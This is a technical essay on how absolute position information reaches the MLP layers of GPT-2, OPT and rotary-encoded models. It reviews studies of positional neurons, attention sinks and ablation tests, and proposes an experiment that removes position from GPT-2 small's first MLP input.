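There is much better evidence that absolute position gets into rotary models than there is for how much of it comes from the causal mask and how much from the residual stream. When Ruscio and colleagues removed the mask without retraining, 35% of the average rise remained in Llama, 9% in Qwen and 12% in Mistral, and they attribute this remainder to the stream. But averaging the per-layer ratios instead gives 62%, 21% and 66%. Their measure also uses scores before softmax, while Z(i) affects the attention weights only after it.

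Either way, if the attention weights depend on position, so do the attention outputs that the MLP receives. This dependence should be strongest for the first few tokens and weak later on, at least in early layers.

In *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in hidden states. They continued training TinyLlama, a rotary model with 1.1 billion parameters, with different position encodings, including rotary encoding, and with none. They averaged the hidden states at each position over 32,000 texts. After the first layer, only about the first four positions had clearly distinct averages. By the seventh layer, the averages differed across all 2,048 positions.

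In models with window attention, where each token could attend only to the previous 512, the number of positions with distinct averages grew by about 512 per layer. MLPs can't move information between positions, so attention must carry the positional signal forward from the initial tokens. Removing the positional part of those tokens also disrupted the averages at later positions.

A rotary model's first MLP therefore probably gets little information about absolute position, except near the start of the sequence. Finding that it ignores position would be less informative about its weights than the same finding in GPT-2, where the position signal is large from the start of the network.

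### Averaged vectors in place of P

With the position averages, the weight comparison can be repeated in a model with no positional table. Let P̂ be the matrix whose row for each position is the average residual stream there, just before an MLP's normalisation, minus the overall average. The right singular vectors of P̂ can replace those of P in the heatmaps, and its rows can replace the centred rows of P in the formula for the position response.

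In Llama and many other recent models, the MLP applies two matrices to its input, passes one of the outputs through a nonlinearity, and multiplies the result by the other output. The comparison therefore has to cover both matrices. Because of the multiplication, one matrix could supply a positional signal and the other a token signal, producing a response to a particular token at particular positions.

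GPT-2 can be used to check the method, because averages taken before its first layer should reproduce the centred rows of P. Comparing later averages with P can then show how closely P still matches the positional signal, which includes whatever attention has added.

Unlike P, P̂ depends on the texts. Documents often begin with titles or dates, so if every text starts at the beginning of a document, the first rows of P̂ will partly reflect typical opening words. Starting the texts at arbitrary points in documents avoids this. Causal models also use the number of preceding tokens, so the averages can depend on how the texts were cut.

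P̂ also contains sampling noise. If position accounts for 2% as much variance as everything else, averaging over 50 texts leaves as much noise as signal. With 5,000 texts, the noise falls to 1% of the signal. The noise hardly matters in GPT-2, where the positional component is large, but in a rotary model it could be mistaken for a positional response. Squaring a response computed from a noisy P̂ biases the result upward. Computing P̂ from two separate sets of texts and multiplying the two responses removes this bias, because the noise in the two sets is independent.

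The first row needs particular care because Llama and Mistral begin every text with the same start token. That token can attend only to itself, so its vector is identical in every text, and Ruscio and colleagues found no variation across eight prompts. Averaging therefore can't separate the effect of position 0 from that of the start token. When they moved the start token to position 8, most of the attention it usually attracts moved with it, so a large part of what looks positional in the first row comes from the token.

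Position information may also span more directions than in GPT-2. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing the single direction that best predicted position reduced the dependence of attention on absolute position by only 3%. A subspace of 30 directions works well for P but might miss much of P̂, so the cutoff for P̂ should be based on the singular values of P̂.

Even with enough texts, an average reflects only shifts in the centre of the distribution. A neuron such as 704, the spelling neuron, might reach extreme values more often near the start of a text, but if the high and low values balance out, its average is the same at every position and P̂ shows no response.

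## Individual neurons and learned features that respond to position

Measurements on a whole layer can miss a few neurons that respond only to position, and these neurons could still give later layers accurate information about where a token is. Researchers have looked for them by recording when each neuron is active on ordinary text.

### Positional neurons in OPT

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2024) studies neurons in OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Like GPT-2, OPT adds a positional vector to each token embedding. Its MLPs use ReLU, so each neuron's output at a given token is either positive or exactly zero.

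They ran texts of 2,048 tokens through the models, taken from Wikipedia, a set of mathematics problems and a collection of computer code. If f(i) is how often a neuron is active at position i, f is how often it is active overall, and T is the number of positions, the mutual information between its activity and position is

I = (1/T) · Σᵢ [ f(i) log(f(i)/f) + (1 − f(i)) log((1 − f(i))/(1 − f)) ]

Mutual information measures how much knowing the position reduces uncertainty about whether the neuron is active. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as positional if I was above 0.05. Some invented neurons show what this threshold lets through, using natural logarithms:

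| Behaviour of the neuron | I |
|---|---|
| Active half the time at every position | 0 |
| Active 30% of the time in the first half of the text, 70% in the second | 0.08 |
| Always active at a tenth of the positions, never elsewhere | 0.33 |
| Always active in the first half, never in the second | 0.69 |
| Always active at the first ten positions, never elsewhere | 0.03 |

The neuron with 0.08 counts as positional, although its activity depends mostly on the text. The last neuron depends only on position but falls below the threshold because ten positions are a small part of 2,048. With base-2 logarithms its value would be 0.045, which is still too low. The researchers began the search after noticing neurons that were active only at the first few positions, so the count may leave out some of the neurons that prompted the search.

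Some neurons above the threshold are oscillatory, meaning they switch on and off repeatedly as position increases. Others switch once, so they are active only before or only after a certain position. In the clearest cases, a neuron is active if and only if the position falls within certain ranges, whether the text is an encyclopedia article or a computer program.

The second layer of the 125-million-parameter model has ten strongly oscillatory neurons. They are active over similar but shifted ranges of positions. Together they cover every position, and none is redundant. A later layer could estimate a token's position from which of the ten are active.

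A helix like GPT-2's could easily produce such neurons. A row of W_in that points along one of the helix's waves gives a value that rises and falls with position, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Rows that point in different directions within the same plane would be active over shifted ranges of positions. But Luo and Love found no periodic pattern in the similarities between the smallest OPT model's positional vectors. The oscillation may come from a weaker wave in the model's positional table, or the first layer may create it.

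The number of positional neurons rises and falls within roughly the first third of the network, then rises and falls again in the later layers, where the patterns are weaker. Because these neurons also occur in later layers, any comparison with the first MLP's weights can show only a limited amount about the whole model.

### What changes with size

Oscillatory neurons are the most common positional type in OPT models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters, and the larger models have none. Between 13 and 66 billion parameters, the models also lose neurons that are always active in one range of positions and never active in another. Most of the remaining positional neurons are either always active in some range or never active in some range, but not both. Voita and colleagues conclude that larger models encode absolute position less exactly, although all the OPT models have absolute positional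 encodings.

The count can't show whether the information itself declines. A neuron that is active 35% of the time in the first half of a text and 65% in the second has a mutual information of 0.046, just below the threshold. A hundred such neurons, if their activity were otherwise independent, could together distinguish the two halves with an error of about 0.1%. Larger models can spread a signal like this over more neurons.

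Neurons that detect tokens are more common in larger models. The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 of them. A neuron counts as a token detector if it responds to a group of one to five tokens, is active at least 95% of the time when one of them appears, and has at least 95% of its activity on those tokens. Most groups are variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter or a preceding space.

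By this definition, whether a token detector is active depends little on position, since a neuron that position often switched off would fail the 95% test. One would expect such neurons from the heatmaps of GPT-2's first MLP. They can coexist with positional neurons because a single W_in can contain rows of both kinds.

The 350-million-parameter OPT model normalises the stream after each attention and MLP block, while the other OPT models normalise it before. It has positional neurons, but its early neurons are not sparse, unlike those of the other models. It is also the only OPT model in which Luo and Love found positional waves like GPT-2's. Nobody has shown that the normalisation causes the waves, but these differences mean that the OPT models vary in more than size.

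### When positional neurons appear in training

Voita and colleagues also trained 125-million-parameter models on OpenWebText and compared them after 50,000, 150,000 and 300,000 batches. All three had strong positional neurons, but only the one trained for 300,000 batches had oscillatory ones.

The late appearance of neurons that respond to position fits badly with the idea that training gradually removes a random positional component from every row. Some neurons evidently receive an error signal that correlates with position late in training. Within one layer, training can remove the positional component from many rows and strengthen it in a few others.

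Another of their models, which had no positional encoding, also learned strong positional neurons. Some were active only before or after a certain point, but none oscillated. These neurons presumably use the same signals from attention that position probes detect in models without encodings.

Voita and colleagues take positional neurons as evidence against the view that every MLP neuron matches a pattern in the text and then promotes likely next tokens. The output weights of strong positional neurons don't seem to favour any meaningful set of words. Describing such a neuron's input or output weights in terms of vocabulary tokens would be misleading.

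### Position neurons in GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) applied the same measure to retrained versions of GPT-2 and found neurons that respond to absolute position in various patterns. These neurons are concentrated in the first three layers, which the singular-vector comparison covers. Because the models were retrained, the result doesn't identify particular rows of W_in in OpenAI's GPT-2 small.

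The researchers mainly wanted to find neurons that recur when training starts from different random weights. They ran 100 million tokens through five copies of a model and correlated the activations of every pair of neurons across copies. From each correlation, they subtracted the value expected after randomly mixing the neurons of a layer. A neuron counted as universal if this excess averaged above 0.5. This was true of 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one GPT-2 medium model and 4.16% of those in a GPT-2 small model.

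The most common type of universal neuron responds to a single word or part of a word, and most of these neurons are in the first two layers. The early MLPs in GPT-2 therefore contain many token neurons and some position neurons, as do those in OPT.

Gurnee and colleagues point out that the position neurons are slightly puzzling. P is a free table, so training could have put any fixed function of position directly into it, with less variation from one text to the next. The neurons may exist because the first attention layer works best with the smooth curve in P, while later layers benefit from sharper signals that switch on over a range of positions. An MLP can add those signals without changing what the first attention layer receives. This is a guess, and testing it would require training P and the first MLP separately.

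To find out when universal neurons appear, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared five GPT-2 small models at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps, a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% to 5.56% and then 5.71%. More than 80% of them were still universal at the next checkpoint, so most had formed by the first checkpoint and stayed universal.

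This does not contradict the late oscillatory neurons in OPT. The rise from 5.56% to 5.71% is a net gain of about 55 neurons in a model with 36,864, enough for several sets of ten such neurons. Nandan and colleagues did not separate position neurons from the rest, and a training step in their models is not equivalent to a step in the OPT experiment. They also found that setting a layer's universal neurons to zero did the most damage in the first layer. Either token neurons or position neurons could be responsible.

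### A neuron that measures distance

A neuron can use positional information even if its average output barely depends on the token's position. Neuron 1168 in GPT-2 small's first MLP responds to a repeated token if the earlier copy is far enough back. It does this using positional vectors that an attention head has copied.

The head is head 5 of the first layer. It attends almost entirely to the current token and its earlier copies, with roughly equal weight on each. (A few common tokens, such as commas and full stops, behave differently.) If the token t occurs at positions i₁ to iₙ, where iₙ is the current position, the head collects approximately

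E(t) + (P(i₁) + … + P(iₙ))/n

before its value and output weights transform the result. The token part is the same whether there is one copy or five, so only the average positional vector shows that the token has occurred before.

Let c(i) be what head 5 adds to neuron 1168 when it copies P(i). c(i) falls almost linearly with position and crosses zero near position 500. Suppose it falls by 0.01 per token. For a token at position 500 with no earlier occurrence, the head adds c(500) = 0. If the same token also appears at position 200, the head adds the average of c(500) and c(200), which is (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5, so the repeat raises the neuron's value.

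Head 5 alone would be a poor detector, because a token at position 100 with no earlier copy gets c(100) = 4, more than the repeated token at position 500. The other heads largely remove this dependence on the current position. Most of them attend mainly to the last 30 or so tokens, whose positional vectors are close to the current token's, and their combined contribution rises as head 5's falls. For a token without copies, the positional contributions from all sources add up to about −0.2 on average after the first 200 positions.

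What a repeat adds to this is

(c(i₁) + … + c(iₙ))/n − c(iₙ) ≈ 0.01 × average distance

where the average includes the current token, at distance zero. An average distance of 100 tokens raises the value by about 1.0. Copies at positions 200 and 500 have an average distance of 150 and raise it by 1.5, and so do copies at 500 and 800. The neuron's strongest activations are on terms that recur perhaps once a paragraph. Very common words tend not to activate it, because their copies are too close together.

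The calculation treats the normalisation before the MLP as a constant and leaves out the neuron's direct response to the current token's embedding. It also covers only the neuron itself, so it doesn't show that later layers use the signal. But it does explain how positional weights can produce an output that depends on distance and hardly on absolute position.

Neither method used so far would reliably find such a neuron. Its average activity may vary little with position, which keeps the mutual information low. The relevant directions are also those of P after head 5's value and output weights transform it, and these need not resemble the directions of P itself.

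### Positional features in a sparse autoencoder

Researchers often study features instead of single neurons. They find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each of a model's internal vectors as a sum of a few of them. A feature is one of these directions, together with a value for how strongly it is present.

One such autoencoder, with 24,576 features, takes the sum E(t) + P(i) in GPT-2 small as its input. Because this sum has only two parts, its features can be tested on every token at every position. A feature's positional score is

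score = max over i of (average over t of f(t, i))

where f(t, i) is the feature's activation for token t at position i. A high score means that at some position the feature is active for most tokens. Only about 50 features have a notable score, around 0.2% of the total.

Before ReLU, the values of these features are close to sine waves over position. Each rises above zero only once in the first 128 positions, so each feature responds to one stretch of the text. The first few positions each have one or more features that respond only to them, while the features for later positions also respond to neighbouring positions. This is consistent with the early rows of P being further apart. Hardly any feature responds to both tokens and positions, as expected when the two tables are nearly perpendicular.

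The positional signal can be large even though there are few positional features. P varies in far fewer dimensions than E, so 50 features can cover the part of P that the autoencoder was trained on. Likewise, a small number of neurons may be enough to represent a large positional signal.

The autoencoder was trained on texts of only 128 tokens, and it fails at later positions. Positional features activate at the wrong positions, and token features activate on the wrong tokens. For example, a feature for arrows such as "->" also responds to "leep" late in the text. The reconstruction is worse than a random vector of similar norm.

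During training, the token features only had to be unresponsive to the first 128 rows of P. The later rows extend in other directions, some of which overlap with token features. Similarly, a matrix may be insensitive to position only over the range of positions it was trained on. This is less of a concern for GPT-2's own weights because its training covered all 1,024 positions.

*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* used autoencoders to study all 12 layers of GPT-2 small. The average activation of the features goes through two cycles over the 1,024 positions in most layers, and four in layers 1 to 3. Setting the positional embeddings to zero or shuffling them removes the pattern, so it comes from those embeddings and not from the usual structure of documents.

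The post suggests that positional features in the early layers may explain the doubled frequency, and calls this speculative. A simpler possibility is that the doubling comes from how the autoencoder divides up the wave. If one group of features is active at the wave's crests and another at its troughs, their average has two peaks per cycle, even if GPT-2 doesn't compute a faster wave.

### The first position

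In many models, the first token's vector grows very long within a few layers and shrinks again near the end of the network. Most of this length lies in a few coordinates with extreme values, known as massive activations. The first token is often also an attention sink.

In GPT-2 small, the first MLP helps produce these values from the positional embedding. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, define an "effective positional encoding" by giving the MLP a positional vector without a token:

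EPE(i) = P(i) + MLP₁(P(i))

At position 0, coordinates 138, 378 and 447 of this vector are all more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. Coordinate 138 holds little of the table P, so the MLP is producing the large value there from the first row of P.

To check that this describes the MLP on real tokens, the researchers ran each token through the MLP with and without the positional vector and took the difference between the outputs. The median cosine between this difference and EPE(i) was above 0.82 at every position and above 0.99 at position 0. When they included attention and normalisation, the median at position 0 was 0.76. Cosine compares only direction, so this check doesn't test whether EPE(i) has the right size.

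They then changed parts of the model and measured the average attention from tokens in the second half of each text to position 0. The texts were 300 samples of prose, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens.

| Change | Average attention to position 0 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the token embedding at position 0 to zero | 0.561 |
| Replace P(0) with P(1) | 0.017 |
| Remove all positional embeddings | 0.099 |
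| Swap the EPE directions of positions 0 and 1 in the first MLP's output | 0.035 |
| Swap the P directions of positions 0 and 1 in the first MLP's output | 0.557 |
| Skip all MLPs | 0.283 |

The sink clearly depends on P(0) and hardly at all on which token comes first. The best evidence for the MLP's role is that swapping the EPE directions almost eliminated the sink, even though P(0) itself stayed in the residual stream. The other swap is weaker evidence than it looks, because it changed only the MLP's output, which may contain little of the raw P direction. It doesn't test what would happen if the raw vector in the stream changed. Skipping all MLPs left half the sink, so attention alone can produce part of it.

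A first MLP that responds this strongly to P(0) can still have an antidiagonal pattern in its heatmap, because P(0) is only one of the 1,024 rows of P. Even if it were three times as long as each of the others, it would account for less than 1% of the table's squared length, and the leading singular vectors of P would mainly describe the remaining positions.

Rotary models have no P(0), but their first tokens have massive activations too. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced these to one or two early MLPs in Llama and Qwen models, such as the second layer's MLP in Llama 2 7B and the seventh layer's in Qwen3 8B. The extreme values persist in the residual stream until late layers add values of the opposite sign.

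For the affected tokens, the nonlinearity in these MLPs changes almost nothing. Multiplying the outputs of the two input matrices therefore makes the result in a coordinate k approximately quadratic:

output_k ≈ λ_k · (s · x)²

Here x is the normalised input, λ_k is a large constant, and s is a direction that all the affected coordinates share. If the input's component along s doubles, the output quadruples. Most tokens have almost no component along s and so produce no extreme values.

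A token at position 0 can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. This allows the early layers to move it towards s. When Sun and colleagues placed each vocabulary item at position 0 in seven models, between 98.4% and 99.9% of the items produced massive activations, though the same items rarely did so later in a text. Most of the items that didn't produce them at position 0 were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed since the start of training.

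Full stops and newlines can also produce massive activations, because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves. So the MLP seems to detect tokens that have received little information from other tokens, and the first token is the most reliable example. Whether this counts as reading position depends partly on the definition, but the MLP's output changes sharply when a token moves from position 0 to position 1.

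After this step, the vector at the first token mostly reflects its position rather than which token it is. Normalisation shrinks the ordinary coordinates relative to the extreme ones, so different first tokens have nearly the same vector, with cosines close to 1 in Llama 2 7B. Later layers therefore receive almost the same input at the first position in every text.

MLPs are efficient at creating massive activations, but a model can also create them without MLPs. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models from scratch with different feed-forward blocks. The largest activation was 3,818 with the usual design and 3,369 with a GELU MLP like GPT-2's. It fell to 688 when a single linear layer replaced each MLP, and to 637 when attention layers replaced the MLPs. Attention sinks formed in all four models.

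### How ten neurons would appear in the weights

A first MLP the size of GPT-2 small's has 3,072 neurons. If ten of them were purely positional, like those in OPT, the rest ignored position, and all rows of the input weights had the same length, the 30-dimensional positional subspace would hold only 10/3,072, or 0.33%, of the squared weight. Reaching the chance level of 3.9% would take 120 such neurons, so a layer can represent position well even when the subspace's share is far below chance.

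Positional rows may be longer than average, because Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons usually have large weights. If the ten rows were twice as long as the others, their share would be 40/3,102, or 1.3%, which is still a third of the chance level.

Inactive neurons could also distort the ten neurons' share of the squared weight. In some early layers of the largest OPT model, more than 70% of neurons were never active on over 20 million tokens, but their rows would still count fully in a singular value decomposition. As an illustration, if 70% of the 3,072 neurons in a GPT-2 small layer were inactive, the ten would hold about 1.1% of the active neurons' squared weight. GPT-2 small may have far fewer inactive neurons than this.

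The singular values set a tighter limit than the total share does. If every row has length 1, a random matrix of this size has squared gains between about 1 and 9, with an average of 4. Ten positional rows spread evenly over the three directions of the helix would give each direction a squared gain of about 3.3. That is near the middle of the range, so the leading directions of P would not line up with the weakest directions of W_in. If the rows instead pointed along ten separate positional directions, each direction would have a squared gain of 1 and rank near the bottom.

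The antidiagonal pattern in GPT-2 small therefore allows perhaps three neurons that read only the helix if their input weight rows are of ordinary length, or more if the rows are shorter or their directions more varied. Trained matrices usually have a wider range of gains than random ones, which would make the smallest gains lower and the limit on these neurons even stricter.

The same 0.33% can also have very different effects on the layer, depending on which directions the positional rows lie in. Ten positional rows spread evenly over all 30 directions would cause about 6% of the variation that the two embeddings produce in the neurons before GELU. Ten rows in the three helix directions, where positions vary most, would cause about 35%. Both figures use the earlier vector lengths, 3.35 for positions and 4 for tokens, and assume that the token rows have no preferred direction. They are probably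 too high for GPT-2, because its W_in favours the directions in which tokens vary most.

Computing the fraction of each row's squared length that lies in the positional subspace would show which case applies. The fraction would be near 3.9% for randomly oriented rows and near 100% for purely positional neurons. Finding neurons like 1168 would require the same calculation with P transformed by each head's value and output weights.

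## Tests that change or remove position information

The weights of an MLP show which inputs it could respond to, and a probe shows what information reaches it, but neither shows whether the model's output depends on that information. For example, suppose two neurons' values both rise by 0.3 when a token moves to a later position. If W_out adds one value to the residual stream and subtracts the other along the same direction, the increases cancel. The MLP's output is then the same at both positions, although a probe would detect position in the hidden layer.

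Testing whether a model uses a direction requires changing the input along that direction, keeping everything else fixed, and measuring the output. Most experiments on position have changed the whole model's input, which affects attention as well as the MLPs.

### Starting a text at a later position

Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, gave models the same sentence with different position numbers. For a shift of k, the input for token t at position i is

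x = E(t) + P(i + k)

With k = 100, a sentence that would normally use rows 1 to 8 of P uses rows 101 to 108. The distances between its words stay the same, and only special tokens come before it. The first special token keeps its usual position, because the models did worse when it moved too.

The test used BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. A model scores a point if it gives the grammatical sentence the lower perplexity. Scores fell sharply for GPT-2, OPT and BART when positions were shifted, but not for RoBERTa. In GPT-2, more than 70% of the sentences had their lowest perplexity with no shift.

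Sinha and colleagues also tested OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters on six tasks, including questions about everyday physics. Accuracy fell by between 2% and 40% with five worked examples in the prompt, and usually fell further without examples. It fell more in larger models. The decline was not steady, and many individual prompts worked best at a nonzero shift.

GPT-2's predictions depend on which rows of P it receives. The shifted input is also unlike anything in training. A token at position 110 normally has 110 tokens before it, but in the shifted sentence it may have only ten, and the model can estimate this number through attention. Some of the drop in performance may come from the conflict between this estimate and the row of P. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a similar mismatch explains why models that predict the next token did worst.

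The experiment can't separate the MLPs' response to position from the effects of changes in attention. On 5,000 BLiMP sentences, position shifts of 100, 200 and 300 drastically changed how far back GPT-2's heads attended, in every layer. Each MLP therefore received different content from attention as well as a different positional vector, so its outputs would have changed even if it didn't respond to position.

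Padding can also shift positions by accident. A program that processes several texts at once pads the shorter ones, and padding on the left moves the real tokens to later positions if the program counts the padding when numbering positions. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 text classifiers from scratch, some built like GPT-2 and some like BERT. Changing only the padded length changed the predicted label in about one in five comparisons for the GPT-2 type and in none for the BERT type, which had its padding on the right.

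Numbering only the real tokens removed the effect, and going back to the old numbering restored it. Qwen3, which uses rotary position embeddings, kept all its labels when padded on the left. These results are good evidence that the learned positional vectors cause the changes. The new numbering worked only if the model had also been trained with it. Introducing it after training lowered accuracy or made the predictions collapse. As in the BLiMP experiment, though, the shift affected both attention and the MLPs.

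### Averaging neighbouring positional vectors

Another experiment replaces each row of GPT-2 small's positional table P with the average of a group of 5, 10 or 20 neighbouring rows, so every position in a group has the same vector. The purpose was to learn how previous-token heads, which attend mainly to the token just before the current one, find that token. If they found it by comparing rows of P, they should fail when ten consecutive tokens share a vector.

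On a prompt that had GPT-2 repeat a quoted string, the model still gave the right word a probability of over 99%, whether that word was "apple" or "orange". The main previous-token heads, in the third, fourth and fifth layers, kept nearly the same attention patterns. Performance began to break down only with groups of about 50 to 100.

The causal mask seems to supply the missing detail. Some early heads attend roughly evenly to all earlier tokens, and their outputs to the residual stream change from each position to the next. Blocking attention to the previous token at every fifth position in the first four layers, while leaving P intact, disrupted the main previous-token head in the fifth layer.

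A later version of the test averaged the positional part of the stream after the early layers had added to it. The test isolated this part by using prompts that repeat one token 1,024 times and subtracting the mean vector. Averaging in groups of ten badly damaged the third-layer head but hardly affected the fifth-layer head, which mostly combines signals from earlier previous-token heads.

The unchanged predictions are weak evidence about the MLPs. Averaging removes only fine detail. A wave that repeats every 500 positions loses about 0.1% of its variance when averaged in groups of 10 and about 12% in groups of 100. An MLP that responds to rough position would have received almost the same input as before. The averaging also changed the input to the attention heads as well as the MLPs.

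In the same work, redirecting the fifth-layer head to the wrong tokens made little difference to GPT-2's copying. When the experiment also doubled the head's output, the model assigned 65% probability to a wrong word and 26% to the right one. Other heads had probably been supplying the same information, and similar redundancy could hide the effect of removing position information from a single MLP.

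### The first MLP as an extended token embedding

Some researchers treat GPT-2 small's first MLP as an extension of the token embedding. They think it turns each token's vector into a more useful one, which later layers use instead of E. One reason is that it is the only MLP whose removal on its own ruins the model's performance.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) tested part of this idea. It calls the first MLP's output for a token, computed without attention to other tokens, the "effective embedding". The test ran GPT-2 small on the first 1,024 tokens of 3,000 documents and subtracted the original token vector, E(t), from the stream just after the first MLP added its output. The average loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

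Later layers can therefore work without E(t), presumably because the first MLP's output contains the token information they use. The result doesn't show that this output depends only on the token, because the MLP still received its full input, including position and attention, and P stayed in the stream.

*Copy Suppression* does use a token-only vector in a further check on head 7 of the eleventh layer, which lowers the probability of words that the model would otherwise repeat. The check covered the tokens this head attended to most in cases where it was especially useful. At each of these tokens, it kept only the part of the head's key input that lay along the token's effective embedding. Attention to these tokens had averaged 0.21, and it changed by a median of −0.09. The median change was −0.06 when the effective embedding was replaced with a vector from a run in which each token could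 attend only to itself and the start token.

So the effective embedding misses much of what the head uses. But nine more layers have added to the residual stream by then, and the missing part could come from any of them.

There seems to be no published figure for how much of the first MLP's real output a token-only input reproduces. Computing one would be simple. Let y be the MLP's output at one place in ordinary text, m(t) the average of y over all occurrences of token t, and ȳ the overall average. Then

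token share = 1 − average |y − m(t)|² / average |y − ȳ|²

No prediction from the token alone can do better than m(t) on the same data. Replacing m(t) with MLP₁(E(t)) would show how close the effective embedding comes to this limit. Adding the average remainder at each position to the prediction would then show how much position contributes.

The nearest published comparison is the one in which Ran-Milo and colleagues ran tokens through the first MLP with and without P(i). Its median cosine of at least 0.82 looks like evidence that the MLP passes on position in much the same way for every token. But the researchers compared the stream after the MLP, so both vectors contain P(i) itself:

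P(i) + [MLP₁(E(t) + P(i)) − MLP₁(E(t))]

P(i) + MLP₁(P(i))

If the two MLP parts were each half as long as P(i), and perpendicular to it and to each other, the cosine would still be 0.8. The cosine is therefore weak evidence about the MLP at most positions. The cosine of 0.99 at position 0 is better evidence, because the MLP adds its own extreme values there.

### Removing position from the MLP's input

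A direct test would remove position from what the first MLP receives and leave the rest of the model alone:

1. Compute the positional subspace from the centred rows of P, and let Π be the projection onto it.
2. Run GPT-2 small on ordinary text. Save the stream vector x′ just before the first MLP at every token, and the average of these vectors, μ.
3. Give the MLP x̃ = x′ − Π(x′ − μ) instead of x′, but leave x′ in the stream.
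4. Normalise x̃ in two ways, once with its own standard deviation and once with that of x′.
5. Compare the MLP's output with its normal output, then run the remaining layers and compare the next-token loss.
6. Repeat the test with random subspaces.

The first attention layer has already run by step 3, so the change can't affect it, but later attention layers receive the altered MLP output. A second run that keeps their attention weights at the original values would show how much of the change in loss comes from changes in where they attend.

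Step 3 uses the mean because zero may be an unnatural value. If the component along a positional direction runs from 2 to 4, setting it to 0 gives the MLP an input it never gets at any position. This shifts every neuron that reads the direction, even though a constant shift has nothing to do with position. Setting the component to its mean, 3, removes only the variation.

With the earlier vector lengths, removing position would cut the length of the sum from 5.22 to about 4, so recomputing the standard deviation would make the token part about 30% larger. That would change the MLP's output even if W_in had no gain in the positional subspace. With the original standard deviation, the output would not change in that case, so any change must come through W_in.

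A natural measure for the output is

output change = average |MLP(x̃) − MLP(x′)|² / average |MLP(x′) − m|²

where m is the MLP's average output. For the loss, the average alone can mislead, because improvements on some tokens cancel damage on others. When *Copy Suppression* replaced its attention head with a simplified version, the replacement preserved 82% of the head's effect by average loss but only 45% by the absolute change at each token. The test should report both.

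Removing position could do more damage than removing a random 30-dimensional subspace just because it removes more variance. With the same lengths and without attention's output, removing position removes about 41% of the variance, compared with 3.9% for the random subspace. A random subspace needs about 317 dimensions to remove 41% of the variance, and removing that many also destroys far more information about the token.

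Both controls are useful, but neither matches the positional subspace in both dimension and removed variance. A closer control is to rotate the removed vector, Π(x′ − μ), into a random 30-dimensional subspace and subtract the rotated vector instead. This changes the input by the same amount in the same number of dimensions. However, it adds variation along the random directions rather than removing it, so it tests how sensitive the MLP is to those directions, not whether the MLP needs them.

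The subspace should come from P, not from a search for directions with a large effect, because such a search can find a subspace that appears important even in an MLP that has learned nothing. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* gave a copy of GPT-2 small's ninth MLP random weights and trained a subspace of its activations to change the model's choice between two names. This subspace had a larger effect than the direction the paper had found in the real MLP.

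Removing the subspace also removes a little token information, because P lies along the weakest directions of E. Subtracting the difference between each position's average vector and μ would avoid this. Neither version would reliably detect neuron 1168, which compares positional vectors that an attention head has copied and transformed.

| Result, compared with the random controls | What it would mean |
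|---|---|
| Output and loss both change less | The first MLP largely ignores position |
| Output changes more, loss hardly changes | The MLP passes on position, but later layers don't need it or get it elsewhere |
| Output and loss both change more | The model uses position through this MLP |
| Changes appear only with recomputed normalisation | Position affects the scale of the input and has little effect through W_in |

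Some effect at position 0 is almost certain, since the first MLP helps turn P(0) into an attention sink. Results for the first few positions should therefore be reported separately, because an average over a whole text could hide them or be dominated by them.

No published version of this exact test seems to exist. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) deletes directions closely tied to position in GPT-2 and Pythia models, using the average stream vector at each position to identify positional information. It measures copying, with a block of tokens that the model sees twice. After the deletion, the loss on the second block rose to within 0.8 to 2.2 nats of the loss on the first, so seeing the block before helped much less. (A rise of 1 nat divides the typical probability of the correct token by about 2.7.)

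The loss on the first block, where there is nothing to copy, changed by at most 1.1 nats in the GPT-2 models and by 2.8 to 4.0 nats in Pythia. The choice of directions matters, because deleting directions chosen by principal component analysis of the activations did more general damage in GPT-2, raising the first-block loss by 3.1 to 7.3 nats. But copying relies heavily on attention, so the result can't establish how much the MLPs use position.

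### Interventions along singular directions

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, intervened on the singular directions of GPT-2 small's attention heads and MLPs. They added each matrix's bias to it as an extra row, decomposed the result, and gave every singular direction a mask value between 0 and 1. For an MLP matrix, direction k then receives the input

m_k · x + (1 − m_k) · x_corrupt

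where x comes from the normal prompt and x_corrupt from a slightly altered prompt with a different answer. Training adjusts the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original while using as few directions as possible.

They tested this on three tasks: working out which of two people receives an object, choosing "he" or "she", and completing a range of years with a larger number. The KL divergence measures how much the predictions changed, with 0 meaning no change.

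| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Same top prediction as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the object | 91.3% | 0.21 | 77% |
| Larger number | 95.2% | 0.23 | 33% |
| "He" or "she" | 96.8% | 0.13 | 86% |

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that a few directions are enough to reproduce the model's behaviour. That holds fairly well for the pronoun task, where accuracy fell only from 77% to 75%, but on the number task two thirds of the top predictions changed. The learned selection preserved the predictions better than keeping the directions with the largest singular values did, so some lower-ranked directions mattered here too.

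The method is poorly suited to finding directions that carry position. If the altered prompt only swaps a name or a number, each word stays at the same position. A purely positional direction then has nearly the same value in x and x_corrupt, so its mask has almost no effect on the output. The penalty on the number of directions pushes the mask to 0, and the direction counts as removed even if the model depends on it. The method would test for position if x_corrupt were the same prompt moved to a different position.

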